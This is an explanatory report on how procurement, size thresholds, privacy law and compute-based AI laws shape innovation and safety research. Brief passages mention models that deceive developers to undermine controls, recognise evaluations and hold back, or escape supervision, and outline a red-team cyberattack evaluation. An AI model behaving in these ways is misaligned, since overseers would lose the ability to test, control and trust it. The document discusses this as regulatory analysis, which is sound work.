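*The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) used share prices to estimate what a research contract is worth to the company that wins it. Agencies must announce larger awards after the stock market closes, so the price on the next trading day should reflect the news. The average contract was worth 19 times the most the company could earn from the contract itself, so investors apparently expected something more valuable to follow.

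The returns are unequal. Only 7.5% of companies received any contract in the top quarter by value. In the draft included in Cioaca's thesis, a contract's value was 12% of its potential revenue at the 5th percentile and about 77 times that revenue at the 95th. The median was 5.9 times for larger companies and 0.8 times for smaller ones. The value of a research contract also predicted later production contracts, but only those awarded without competition, and only for companies that were large or could manufacture their own designs.

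These multiples depend heavily on the method. Share prices move for many reasons, and after about half of the awards the winner's shares did worse than the market. Arora and colleagues assume that an award never reduces a company's value, and they attribute about 6% of the price variation on those days to the contract. They multiply the estimated gain by the company's market value. If the method assigns a gain of 0.2% to a company worth $50 billion, the contract's estimated value is $100 million, even if it pays only $5 million. For a company worth $500 million, the same percentage comes to $1 million. Part of large companies' advantage may therefore come from the calculation. The link between the estimates and later production contracts is better evidence, because it is based on what the companies later sold.

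### What governments ask for

Purchasing can also change which questions companies work on, and the wording of the request seems to matter. Howell and colleagues studied a US Air Force programme that buys research from small companies. The Air Force names a specific topic in conventional competitions, while in open ones companies can propose anything they think it could use. *Buyers of First Resort* describes the data as 7,229 proposals from 3,170 companies between 2017 and 2019. The study compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

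Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to win a later military contract outside the programme. Cioaca reports that it also led to more and better patents, while winning a conventional competition had no significant effect. An agency that describes a narrow problem may exclude solutions it has not thought of. However, the two kinds of competition probably attracted different companies, so the wording of the competitions may not explain the whole difference.

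Other studies that Cioaca reviews give mixed results on how government policy affects the direction of corporate research. Slavtchev and Wiederhold found that each dollar of government purchasing that moved from low-technology to high-technology industries added 21 cents of private research spending. Krieger and Zipperer found that companies with government contracts that set environmental requirements introduced more environmentally friendly products, but only if they were small or medium-sized, the opposite of the pattern for papers. Nemet found no evidence that policies to create demand for wind power in California in the 1980s led to important turbine patents. Buyers there could get more electricity by installing more turbines of existing designs.

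Government contracts can also direct research by giving companies data, as China's purchases of facial-recognition software show. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared companies whose police contracts gave them access to a lot of surveillance video with companies whose contracts gave them little. Those with more video went on to release more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the government. The companies could hardly have bought this data elsewhere, so the sale itself was only part of the incentive. The contracts also encouraged progress in surveillance, which many people would not consider a benefit.

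### Promised markets for vaccines

Vaccines are a closer parallel to AI safety, because they protect people who do not pay for them. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied American policies that made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and the limits on producers' liability that followed the withdrawals of the 1970s and 1980s. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold, but she found no similar increase in earlier stages of research. Companies seem to have taken existing ideas into trials because these could reach the larger market soonest.

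In an advance market commitment, a buyer explicitly promises to pay a set price for a product that meets a published standard, up to a fixed total, and pays nothing if no company succeeds. The buyer doesn't have to choose a company or a technical approach in advance. The company bears the risk of failure, so the commitment must be large enough for the reward for success to make up for the chance of failure. If a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of working, the company must expect at least $500 million in profit on sales, before research costs, if it succeeds.

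The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise doses for poor countries. Companies could charge up to $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 on about 430 million doses. The wider programme vaccinated more than 150 million children. However, the first suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, already had vaccines on sale or in the last stages of development, and critics concluded that the fund had paid for supply and not invention. Its designers replied that they had aimed to increase supply, because poor countries had often waited more than a decade for vaccines used elsewhere, and that the promise gave companies a reason to build factories. Either way, the case is weak evidence that a commitment would produce a technology that does not yet exist.

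### The conditions and AI safety

Government purchasing has led companies to do research mainly when the government was a large customer, could tell whether the product worked, and made an offer to buy that companies believed. Lasers met all three conditions. Military agencies paid rival teams to build the first one, which appeared in 1960, and then kept buying lasers while private demand was small. *Buyers of First Resort* puts the Defense Department's share of the laser market at 63.4% as late as 1969.

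AI safety only partly meets the first condition. Governments are large enough customers to matter to some leading developers, but other leading developers sell them nothing. Unlike the early laser market, the commercial market for AI does not depend on military orders.

Whether the second condition, a checkable result, can be met depends on the safety property being tested. An agency can hire people to attack a model and count how often its safeguards fail, though it learns only about the attacks they try. It has no comparable test for whether a model would pursue the wrong goal in a situation that nobody has foreseen. As long as the agency can recognise success, it can keep the specification broad and leave the method to the company, as the open Air Force competitions suggest.

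A credible later sale is the condition that AI safety least clearly meets. The government would have to promise a substantial order to a company that achieved some new safety property, and companies would have to believe that the government would not buy a cheaper or more capable system that lacked the property. No government appears to have made such a promise for a property beyond what existing methods can deliver. Like the large companies in the American studies, leading AI developers can turn their own research into a finished product. A small safety laboratory cannot, and would probably have to sell its results to one of those developers or work under a contract that pays its full costs.

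## Regulation and innovation: size thresholds, privacy law and managers' stated plans

The prospect of a government order makes it more profitable for a company to grow, but a rule that takes effect once a company reaches a certain size makes growth less profitable. France has many such rules, which apply to companies with 50 or more employees and closely resemble a compute threshold. Economists have measured how these rules affect invention.

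### Firms that stop at 49 employees

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied whether companies invent less to avoid reaching that size. They used tax records to follow 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 and matched the firms to their patents. All the firms had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data, and only 4,084 filed any patents.

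In 2000 France had about three times as many firms with 40 to 45 employees as with 50 to 55. Small firms outnumber large ones in most countries, but France has a bulge just below 50 employees that does not appear in American data. Some of these firms may have reported fewer staff than they had.

Patenting shows a similar break. The share of firms with a patent rises with size in almost a straight line, drops suddenly just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly. A successful invention might force a firm with 48 employees to hire more people, so such a firm has less reason to innovate. But firms that are content to stay at 48 may be less ambitious, and might invent little whatever the law.

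A stronger test uses growth in a firm's export markets. A French firm that already sold many cars in China in 2000 gained from the later boom in Chinese car buying, whatever its own plans. Aghion and colleagues calculated each firm's exposure to such changes from what it exported in its first year of data and what the countries it sold to later imported from everywhere except France. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, 10% growth in a firm's export markets led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees showed no such increase and, if anything, patented less. The result held when the researchers allowed each firm its own trend, so a lasting lack of ambition does not explain it.

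### From a dip to a national loss

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues used a model that treats the rules as a tax on the profits of every firm with at least 50 employees. Firms above the threshold keep less of what they would earn by growing, so they invent less, and firms just below it have the most to lose from growing. The size of the tax comes from comparing how fast patenting rises with firm size on each side of the threshold. The slope above it is 94.9% of the slope below it. Given an assumption about how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it, this means that:

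(1 − tax)² = 0.949, so the tax is about 2.6%

In the model, a tax of 2.6% reduces innovation in France by 5.7% and lowers annual economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated loss of innovation was 5.4%.

The national figure is much less certain than the dip below 50 employees. The two slopes, 1.80 and 1.71, differ by 0.09, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.22, so the difference could be due to chance. Aghion and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100,000 random pairs of slopes consistent with their data, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of about 1% to about 10.5%. Changing the assumption about research costs moves the main estimate between 2.9% and 9.2%. However, they found no sign that the slope flattens at 50 employees in British or American data, which suggests that French law is responsible for the flattening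 in France.

The estimate covers only the costs of the rules. In a summary for ThePrint, Aghion and colleagues note that the rules could still be worthwhile if society values job security highly enough.

### Which inventions the rules discouraged

A firm that will face extra costs for crossing the threshold may want an invention large enough to take it well past 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues therefore separated the most important patents from the rest by how often later patents cited them. Near the threshold, the response to growing export markets fell sharply for the bottom 90% of patents but not measurably for the top 10%. The results were similar when they judged patents by how much their wording differed from earlier patents in the field. The two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.1, so their agreement is reassuring. Allowing for both kinds of invention reduces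 the estimated national loss only slightly, to 5.3%.

Regulation may not generally spare the most important research. Griffith and Macartney, whose work Aghion and colleagues cite, compared subsidiaries of multinational companies in countries with different levels of job protection and found that stricter protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. Other researchers found that American states had more innovation after they made it harder to dismiss workers, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to fire them. These laws apply to firms of many sizes, so they do not give a firm the same reason to stop growing that a size threshold does.

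The French rules also redirected research. When their export markets grew, firms near the threshold became more likely to patent automation technology and less likely to patent other things. Automation let them produce more without hiring, so this research helped them avoid the rule, whether or not it served the rule's purpose. Similarly, an AI developer might look for ways to get more capability from the same compute to stay below a compute threshold.

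A rule that limits the harm itself can have a more useful effect. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years, although no carmaker had a system ready for mass production that could do it. Congress and the regulator later postponed some of the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Much of this work was further development of a basic device that dated from the 1950s. Carmakers could not escape the limit by staying small. The government could check compliance by measuring exhaust, whereas a duty to make AI models safe would be harder to check.

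This history has no comparison group, so it does not show how much of the work would have happened anyway. But it illustrates the argument, made in 1995 by Michael Porter (the critic of American product liability) and Claas van der Linde, that environmental regulation can lead companies to innovate. The French labour rules were a poor test of that argument because a company could comply without inventing anything.

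### A small French firm and an AI company

Even a 2.6% tax can stop a firm from growing, because it applies to all of the firm's profit as soon as the firm crosses the threshold. Suppose, as in the model, that profit is proportional to the number of employees. A firm with 49 employees earns 49 units of profit. If it hires one more person, it earns 50 × 0.974 = 48.7 units, which is less than before. It earns more than it did with 49 employees only when it reaches 51.

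In the earlier example of a compute threshold, compliance cost a developer $8 million. If the developer paid this every year, it would equal 2.6% of a profit of about $300 million. A developer with a higher profit would bear a lighter burden, relative to its profit, than the French firms. That burden would shrink as profit grew, to less than 0.3% of a profit of $3 billion. The $8 million is an invented figure, and many AI developers lose money, so this shows only how the comparison works.

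The French rules, by contrast, act like a tax that keeps taking a share of profit as a firm grows. About 80% of the estimated national loss comes from lower innovation by firms of a given size, mostly those already above the threshold. A fixed compliance cost would not discourage large developers in this way, but a cost that rose with every new model or product would work more like the French rules.

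The French rules also apply to a whole company, whereas a compute threshold usually applies to a model. An AI company can train one model above the threshold and keep its others below it, so a cluster of models just under the threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the company has stopped growing.

### New privacy documents and new privacy research

The closest digital comparison is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which covers organisations of every size that handle personal data, including AI developers. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed peer-reviewed research on European data protection law from 1995 to March 2022 and found "little or no" research that evaluated the GDPR against its stated objectives.

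Researchers had mostly studied topics on which data was easy to collect. A person's right to see the data an organisation holds about them received more attention than the law's other personal rights combined. Privacy policies were also a popular subject, because companies publish them and archives keep old versions. Few studies looked at data security or at the assessments organisations must make before using data in risky ways, and some parts of the law had attracted no empirical research at all.

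Studies of privacy policies show that companies changed what they wrote. One comparison of policies from before and after the GDPR found that the text had clearly improved, although many still explained users' rights poorly. Another study found that the policies of 31 apps that handle health data from wearable devices claimed to comply with the GDPR but remained vague about why the companies wanted the data.

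*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI developers. The policies were vague despite being about 54% longer than those for older kinds of software, and they required college-level reading ability. Developers often revised them when launching a product, and also in response to regulators, usually after a delay. Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in a case partly about what its policy failed to disclose. Tao and colleagues also found that developers reused one another's clauses with small changes.

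Copying a clause from a rival's privacy policy is purely compliance work, because a lawyer can add it without anyone learning how to train a model on less personal data.

The law seems to have given researchers some new questions. It requires organisations to collect only the data they need but gives little detail on how. Li and colleagues report that computer scientists have tried to turn this principle into working methods. Others have built software that checks whether privacy policies comply with the law. In a test on 24 policies, one such tool found 96% of what it was built to find, and 85% of what it flagged was correct. These methods are new, but their developers might have studied privacy without the law.

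An analyst could use the same design as for interpretability to test whether the GDPR caused this work. Differential privacy, which protects people in a data set by adding random noise to the results, would be the favoured topic, and other computer security research would be the comparison.

Studies of innovation in general don't measure how a law affects research on the problem it addresses. Li and colleagues cite research by Rebecca Janßen and others, based on data about 4.1 million apps, which found that the number of new apps fell by half after the GDPR. Some of the missing apps may have depended on collecting personal data that the law was meant to protect. Research on privacy could still have increased, just as French firms patented more automation while patenting less overall.

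### What managers say they would do

Governments rarely choose at random which companies must obey a law. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) instead chose at random which managers would read about one. Their online survey in August 2019 covered 1,245 American managers in healthcare, retail or transport, at businesses with at least 50 employees.

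Every manager read a short introduction to AI in business. The control group then read that companies would need to think about safety, bias, privacy and transparency, with no mention of regulation. The other managers read about one of four kinds of law:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposal in Congress, would have required companies to report to the government on how their AI systems affected safety, fairness and privacy.
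- Managers in the industry-specific group read about the plans of the federal regulator for their own industry.
- Existing law already made companies liable for negligent uses of AI and for discrimination in hiring.
- California's new privacy law would require companies to disclose how they used personal data.

The managers then answered questions about their plans for the next year. On average, they expected to use AI in 3.4 business processes and gave 22% of a hypothetical AI budget to research and development and 15% to AI strategy. The table shows how each group's answers differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

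| What managers read about | Business processes using AI | AI strategy's share of budget | Research and development's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed general AI law | −0.55* | +3.0 points* | +0.1 points |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39 | +2.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Existing law | −0.62* | +2.7 points | +0.3 points |
| California privacy law | −0.44* | +0.4 points | +0.6 points |

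Reading about the general law reduced planned uses of AI by about 16%. Managers in that group moved money towards strategy, and seem to have taken some of it from staff training. The share for research hardly changed, but the 95% margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large shift. None of the texts had a clear overall effect on plans to file AI patents, launch new AI products or cooperate with other institutions on research. Reading about the general law made healthcare managers more likely to plan patents and retail managers less likely.

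Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific regulation discourages AI less than a general law does. The evidence is weak, because the difference between managers who read about industry-specific regulation and those who read about a general law could easily be due to chance. The transport managers in the industry-specific group also read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation, so they were responding partly to a promise of lighter regulation.

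The managers seem to have reacted more to a reminder than to the content of a law. Planned AI use fell most when they were told about laws that already applied to them. The fall was also concentrated in companies with revenue below $10 million, although the proposed general law would have covered only companies with revenue of at least $50 million or data on more than a million consumers.

Stated plans are weak evidence about research for other reasons too. The managers finished the survey in about seven minutes, and changing an imaginary budget had no consequences for them. The experiment predated ChatGPT, and the survey had no questions about safety research. Money for AI "strategy" might go to a consultant, a compliance plan or something unrelated to either. A later version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen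 and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on ethical concerns and planned AI use. In a Brookings summary of that version, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the research team acknowledges that it measured intentions and not behaviour.

Most of the managers also came from companies that use AI rather than develop it. The Brookings summary suggests that a rule could slow innovation among users while encouraging developers to invest in neglected areas. The experiment offers some support for one part of this idea. All four texts made managers attach more importance to AI safety, and customers who care more about safety might lead developers to work on it, as doctors seem to have done with makers of CT scanners. But the same managers planned to use less AI, so developers might lose some of the sales that would pay for the research.

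## What AI developers did under compute-based rules

The managers in that experiment divided an imaginary budget, but developers of the largest AI models have had legal duties since August 2025, when the European Union's rules for them began to apply. California's rules followed in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, so by December 2026 companies could have done no more than prepare for them.

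### The rules as of December 2026

The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable and widely used that their failure or misuse could do damage across the Union. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also add a model that used less compute.

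The American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and concern "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, gives the definition that New York and Illinois also use. It covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

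| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for full duties | None | Over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
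| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Under the American laws, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has much lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. The penalties in the table apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

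The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out a fine that grows with a company's turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the same developer could be fined $1 million per violation, which is less than a large developer might spend on computing in a day.

Legislators weakened the first two American bills before they became law. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, lists changes that answered opponents' concerns, including dropping the independent audits planned for 2030 and raising the $100 million revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that New York's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 reduced the maximum penalties,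 which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also removed an audit requirement.

### Which duties need new research

A developer can meet most of these duties with knowledge it already has. The table sorts the duties by how fully known methods can meet them, and the sorting is a judgment.

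| Duty | Are known methods enough? |
|---|---|
| Publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses | Yes |
| Write and publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor to check compliance | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Mostly, though a company may not notice that a model has deceived it |
| Protect the model from theft | Against ordinary criminals, but perhaps not against a foreign intelligence service |
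| Decide what level of capability is dangerous | Partly |
| Evaluate systemic risks with state-of-the-art tools | Partly, because models outgrow existing tests |
| Manage the risk that a model in use inside the company gets around its supervisors | Often not |

The last duty comes closest to requiring new knowledge, because nobody has a reliable way to show that a very capable model will stay under control. But SB 53 only requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches this risk and nine other subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail". Neither sets a level of safety that the model must reach, so a company without a good method can comply by describing an inadequate one.

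The American laws also penalise a company that breaks its own framework. This makes the company's promises more credible but gives it a reason to promise less. An ambitious plan to solve an open research problem would create legal risk if the research failed, so a vague plan would be legally safer.

The incident rules have a similar weakness. One type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company would need good monitoring to notice this, and researchers are still working on better monitoring. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for such incidents has nothing to report.

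Illinois' audits will mainly create work for auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual check on whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. There are few such experts, so audits could take some of them away from research.

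### From a sentence in the law to a laboratory test

A single phrase in the European duty to evaluate models can lead to both routine testing and research. Developers must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, and document attempts to make the model misbehave.

The Act leaves much open, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. Signatories agree to look for unexpected behaviour as well as known dangers, and normally to bring in outside evaluators.

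For cyberattacks, a developer might proceed as follows:

1. Its staff decide which attack worries them, such as a small criminal gang using the model to break into a hospital's network.
2. They build an imitation network and give the model the tools that such a gang would have.
3. They try hard to get the model to succeed, with better instructions, extra software and repeated attempts, because real criminals would do the same.
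4. They check whether the model recognised the test and held back.
5. They add safeguards if the model is dangerous, then attack the safeguards.
6. Outside evaluators repeat some of the work, and the company sends a report to the Commission's AI Office.

Many developers know how to do most of this. Step 2 becomes a research problem when the model breaks into every network the staff can build, and step 4 is unsolved.

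Rare failures are also difficult to rule out. If a safeguard holds in all of n independent attempts to defeat it, the staff can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. With 100 attempts, that limit is 3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in a million attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 attempts, or $6 million if each costs $20. A company that had to prove this for every new model would have a financial reason to fund research into cheaper ways of predicting rare failures.

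The law doesn't require that much proof, though. A duty to match the state of the art pushes a careless developer to catch up with the best one, but puts less pressure on the best one to improve. The leader might even hesitate to publish a more thorough and expensive test, because regulators could then expect it to run that test on every model. But its rivals would have to run the test too, which might suit a leader that could easily afford it.

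### What companies did before and after each date

All the main developers had begun publishing safety frameworks before any of these duties applied.

| Company | First published framework | Months before the EU duties began |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 15 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 6 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 |

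California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, but that some were not reporting enough. New York's law contains nearly the same finding.

Outside testing also began before the compute-based rules. The group now called METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and OpenAI published a long safety report with the model. SB 53 lets developers include the information the law requires in a report of this kind, so a company that already published such reports may have had little to add.

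Calling all this voluntary may understate the influence of law. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several companies also promised governments to publish frameworks by the following February. They may have hoped that good behaviour would prevent stricter rules.

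xAI, which lagged behind other developers, is the clearest possible example of the law changing a company's behaviour. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, then published one in August along with a final version of its framework. The EU duties began that month, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the code. But researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the omission, which could explain the change equally well.

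The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are carrying it out, though here the regulator is describing the success of its own policy. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act by other means, so comparing it with the signatories would at best show the effect of the code, not of the Act.

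The American laws also leave no large developer that is not covered by them to use as a comparison. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any company whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

SB 53 added some duties that companies had not generally taken on. A large developer must give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, every three months by default. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Before the law, a company could revise its promises freely. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI revised its framework to allow it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

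Outsiders cannot see whether the new summaries led to better research, because SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and documents from developers and fine those that fail to supply them properly, but it does not normally publish the answers. Even a public request would not show that a developer's research had improved, since the regulator might send one out of curiosity or suspicion and the developer might need only lawyers to answer it.

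More evidence should appear over the next few years. California must publish anonymous totals of serious incidents every year from 2027 and New York from 2028. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois bill, developers must publish redacted copies of their audits. An evaluator who wants to use these documents should record what each company does now, before the audits start.

### Models just below the threshold

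There is no good evidence that developers have stopped training just short of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid the rules, and there are several reasons to expect that few would do so.

Most of the burden in the American laws depends on revenue, so keeping a model below the compute threshold reduces a small company's burden very little. A large company would have to keep all its models below 10²⁶ to avoid the burden, and would then sell weaker products than its rivals. In Europe, a developer can contest the presumption instead of shrinking the model. The Commission's guidelines also limit developers' ability to avoid the rules by releasing smaller variants. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a smaller variant of a large model can still count as a general-purpose model because of the larger one it came from.

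Even if bunching existed, outsiders would struggle to find it. They usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and disclosed its number of parameters (the values inside a model that training adjusts) and training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold. The version with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the threshold. Meta had also trained a 70-billion-parameter model in the previous generation, and that size suits the hardware many users own, so the smaller model may not be evidence of bunching.

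Many leading companies no longer publish these figures, and an estimate made without them could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In the earlier example with a compliance cost of $8 million, only developers planning to use up to 1.6 times the threshold would shrink their training runs, so the error in the estimates would be larger than the gap the analyst was trying to detect.

Crowell & Moring report that only a few models exceed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

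### Whether compute is the right trigger

Those projections point to a weakness in any fixed threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer the most advanced. At the same time, better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2029 to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The American laws would not cover the newer model, even though it would have the same dangerous abilities.

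Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computing power used to run a model. A developer can make a model better at a hard task by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. SB 53 does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. But two companies could run the same model, and the threshold would treat them identically even if one used a thousand times as much computing power per task.

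EU lawmakers anticipated that more efficient training would make a fixed compute threshold outdated. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can amend it without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Duties would begin when a company spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a modern AI system may combine several models with other software, so its dangers don't all come from one training run. Some dangers come from the company itself, such as sabotage of a safety system by an employee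 or theft of an unpublished training method. They also note that only five to ten American companies build the most advanced systems, so identifying them should be feasible.

Their proposal has another advantage for safety research. A rule about a model naturally leads to tests shortly before its release, whereas under a rule about a company, regulators could ask what the company is learning about safety across all its projects, including those it never releases.

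The main argument for basing rules on compute is that a developer can measure it in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning, including deciding how much computing power to use, so a developer knows before it starts whether it will cross the threshold. If it will, it must notify the AI Office within two weeks of knowing. By contrast, a company may not know its annual research spending until the year is over, and accountants can disagree about what counts as research.

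The American laws already mix the two approaches, since the full duties apply only to a company with both a very large model and $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor substitute for research spending. A new company could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a very dangerous model before selling anything. It would have only the light duties of a small developer until the year after its revenue passed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which is based on research spending, would apply to it earlier.

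### Reserving computing power for safety

A rule could require companies to devote a fixed share of their resources to safety, instead of requiring tests or documents. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known proposal of this type. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but no law requires them to do so.

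In 2023, OpenAI pledged one safety team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", as Arbel quotes it, but the team reportedly got 1% to 2%. The pledge covered a fixed amount of hardware, so a company whose computing power then grew tenfold could keep such a promise while giving safety only 2% of the new total. This may not be what happened at OpenAI, since Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. A law that reserves compute for safety would still need to state the share as a percentage of current computing power and name someone to check it.

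Even then, compliance would be hard to check, because a company can meet a quota by relabeling other work as safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power to build its models, and a law requires it to use 25 of them for safety. The developer could relabel 25 units of its existing work.

| Work | Units | Label before the law | Label after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 5 | Safety | Safety |
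| Training models to follow instructions | 10 | Product | Safety |
| Reducing false statements | 6 | Product | Safety |
| Routine tests before release | 4 | Product | Safety |
| Making models more capable | 75 | Capability | Capability |

The share of compute counted as safety research rises from 5% to 25% without any change in the work being done. The company wouldn't need to lie, because all three relabelled activities do make its products safer in some sense. If an auditor rejected them, the company could fill the quota by running the same safety test thousands of times, without anyone learning anything from it.

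Arbel considers a similar problem with tax credits for safety research. He thinks companies that already spend heavily on capability research would have no economic reason to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into it, especially given the risk to their reputations. That is plausible for a small subsidy, but a 25% quota gives companies a stronger reason to evade it, because honest compliance in this example would take 20 units of computing power away from work that earns money.

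A regulator could make relabelling harder by listing the kinds of research that count, or by requiring companies to publish what they learn. It could also require each company to spend more on these activities than it did before anyone proposed the law. But a list may leave out the most original ideas, publication may reveal how to defeat a safeguard, and few companies have reliable records of their earlier spending.

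In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed that AI companies change their research priorities only if automating the development of better AI becomes dangerous. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would first define the point at which this automation is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

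This design avoids burdening harmless research, but the second permitted use is very broad. A company could move staff from its riskiest project to selling last year's model to hospitals and still comply fully. That might reduce the danger by slowing the risky work, as it does in Gan's model of a race, but it would produce no safety research. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether such a policy would do more good than harm, and mainly recommend preparing for it.

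### The security incidents of summer 2026

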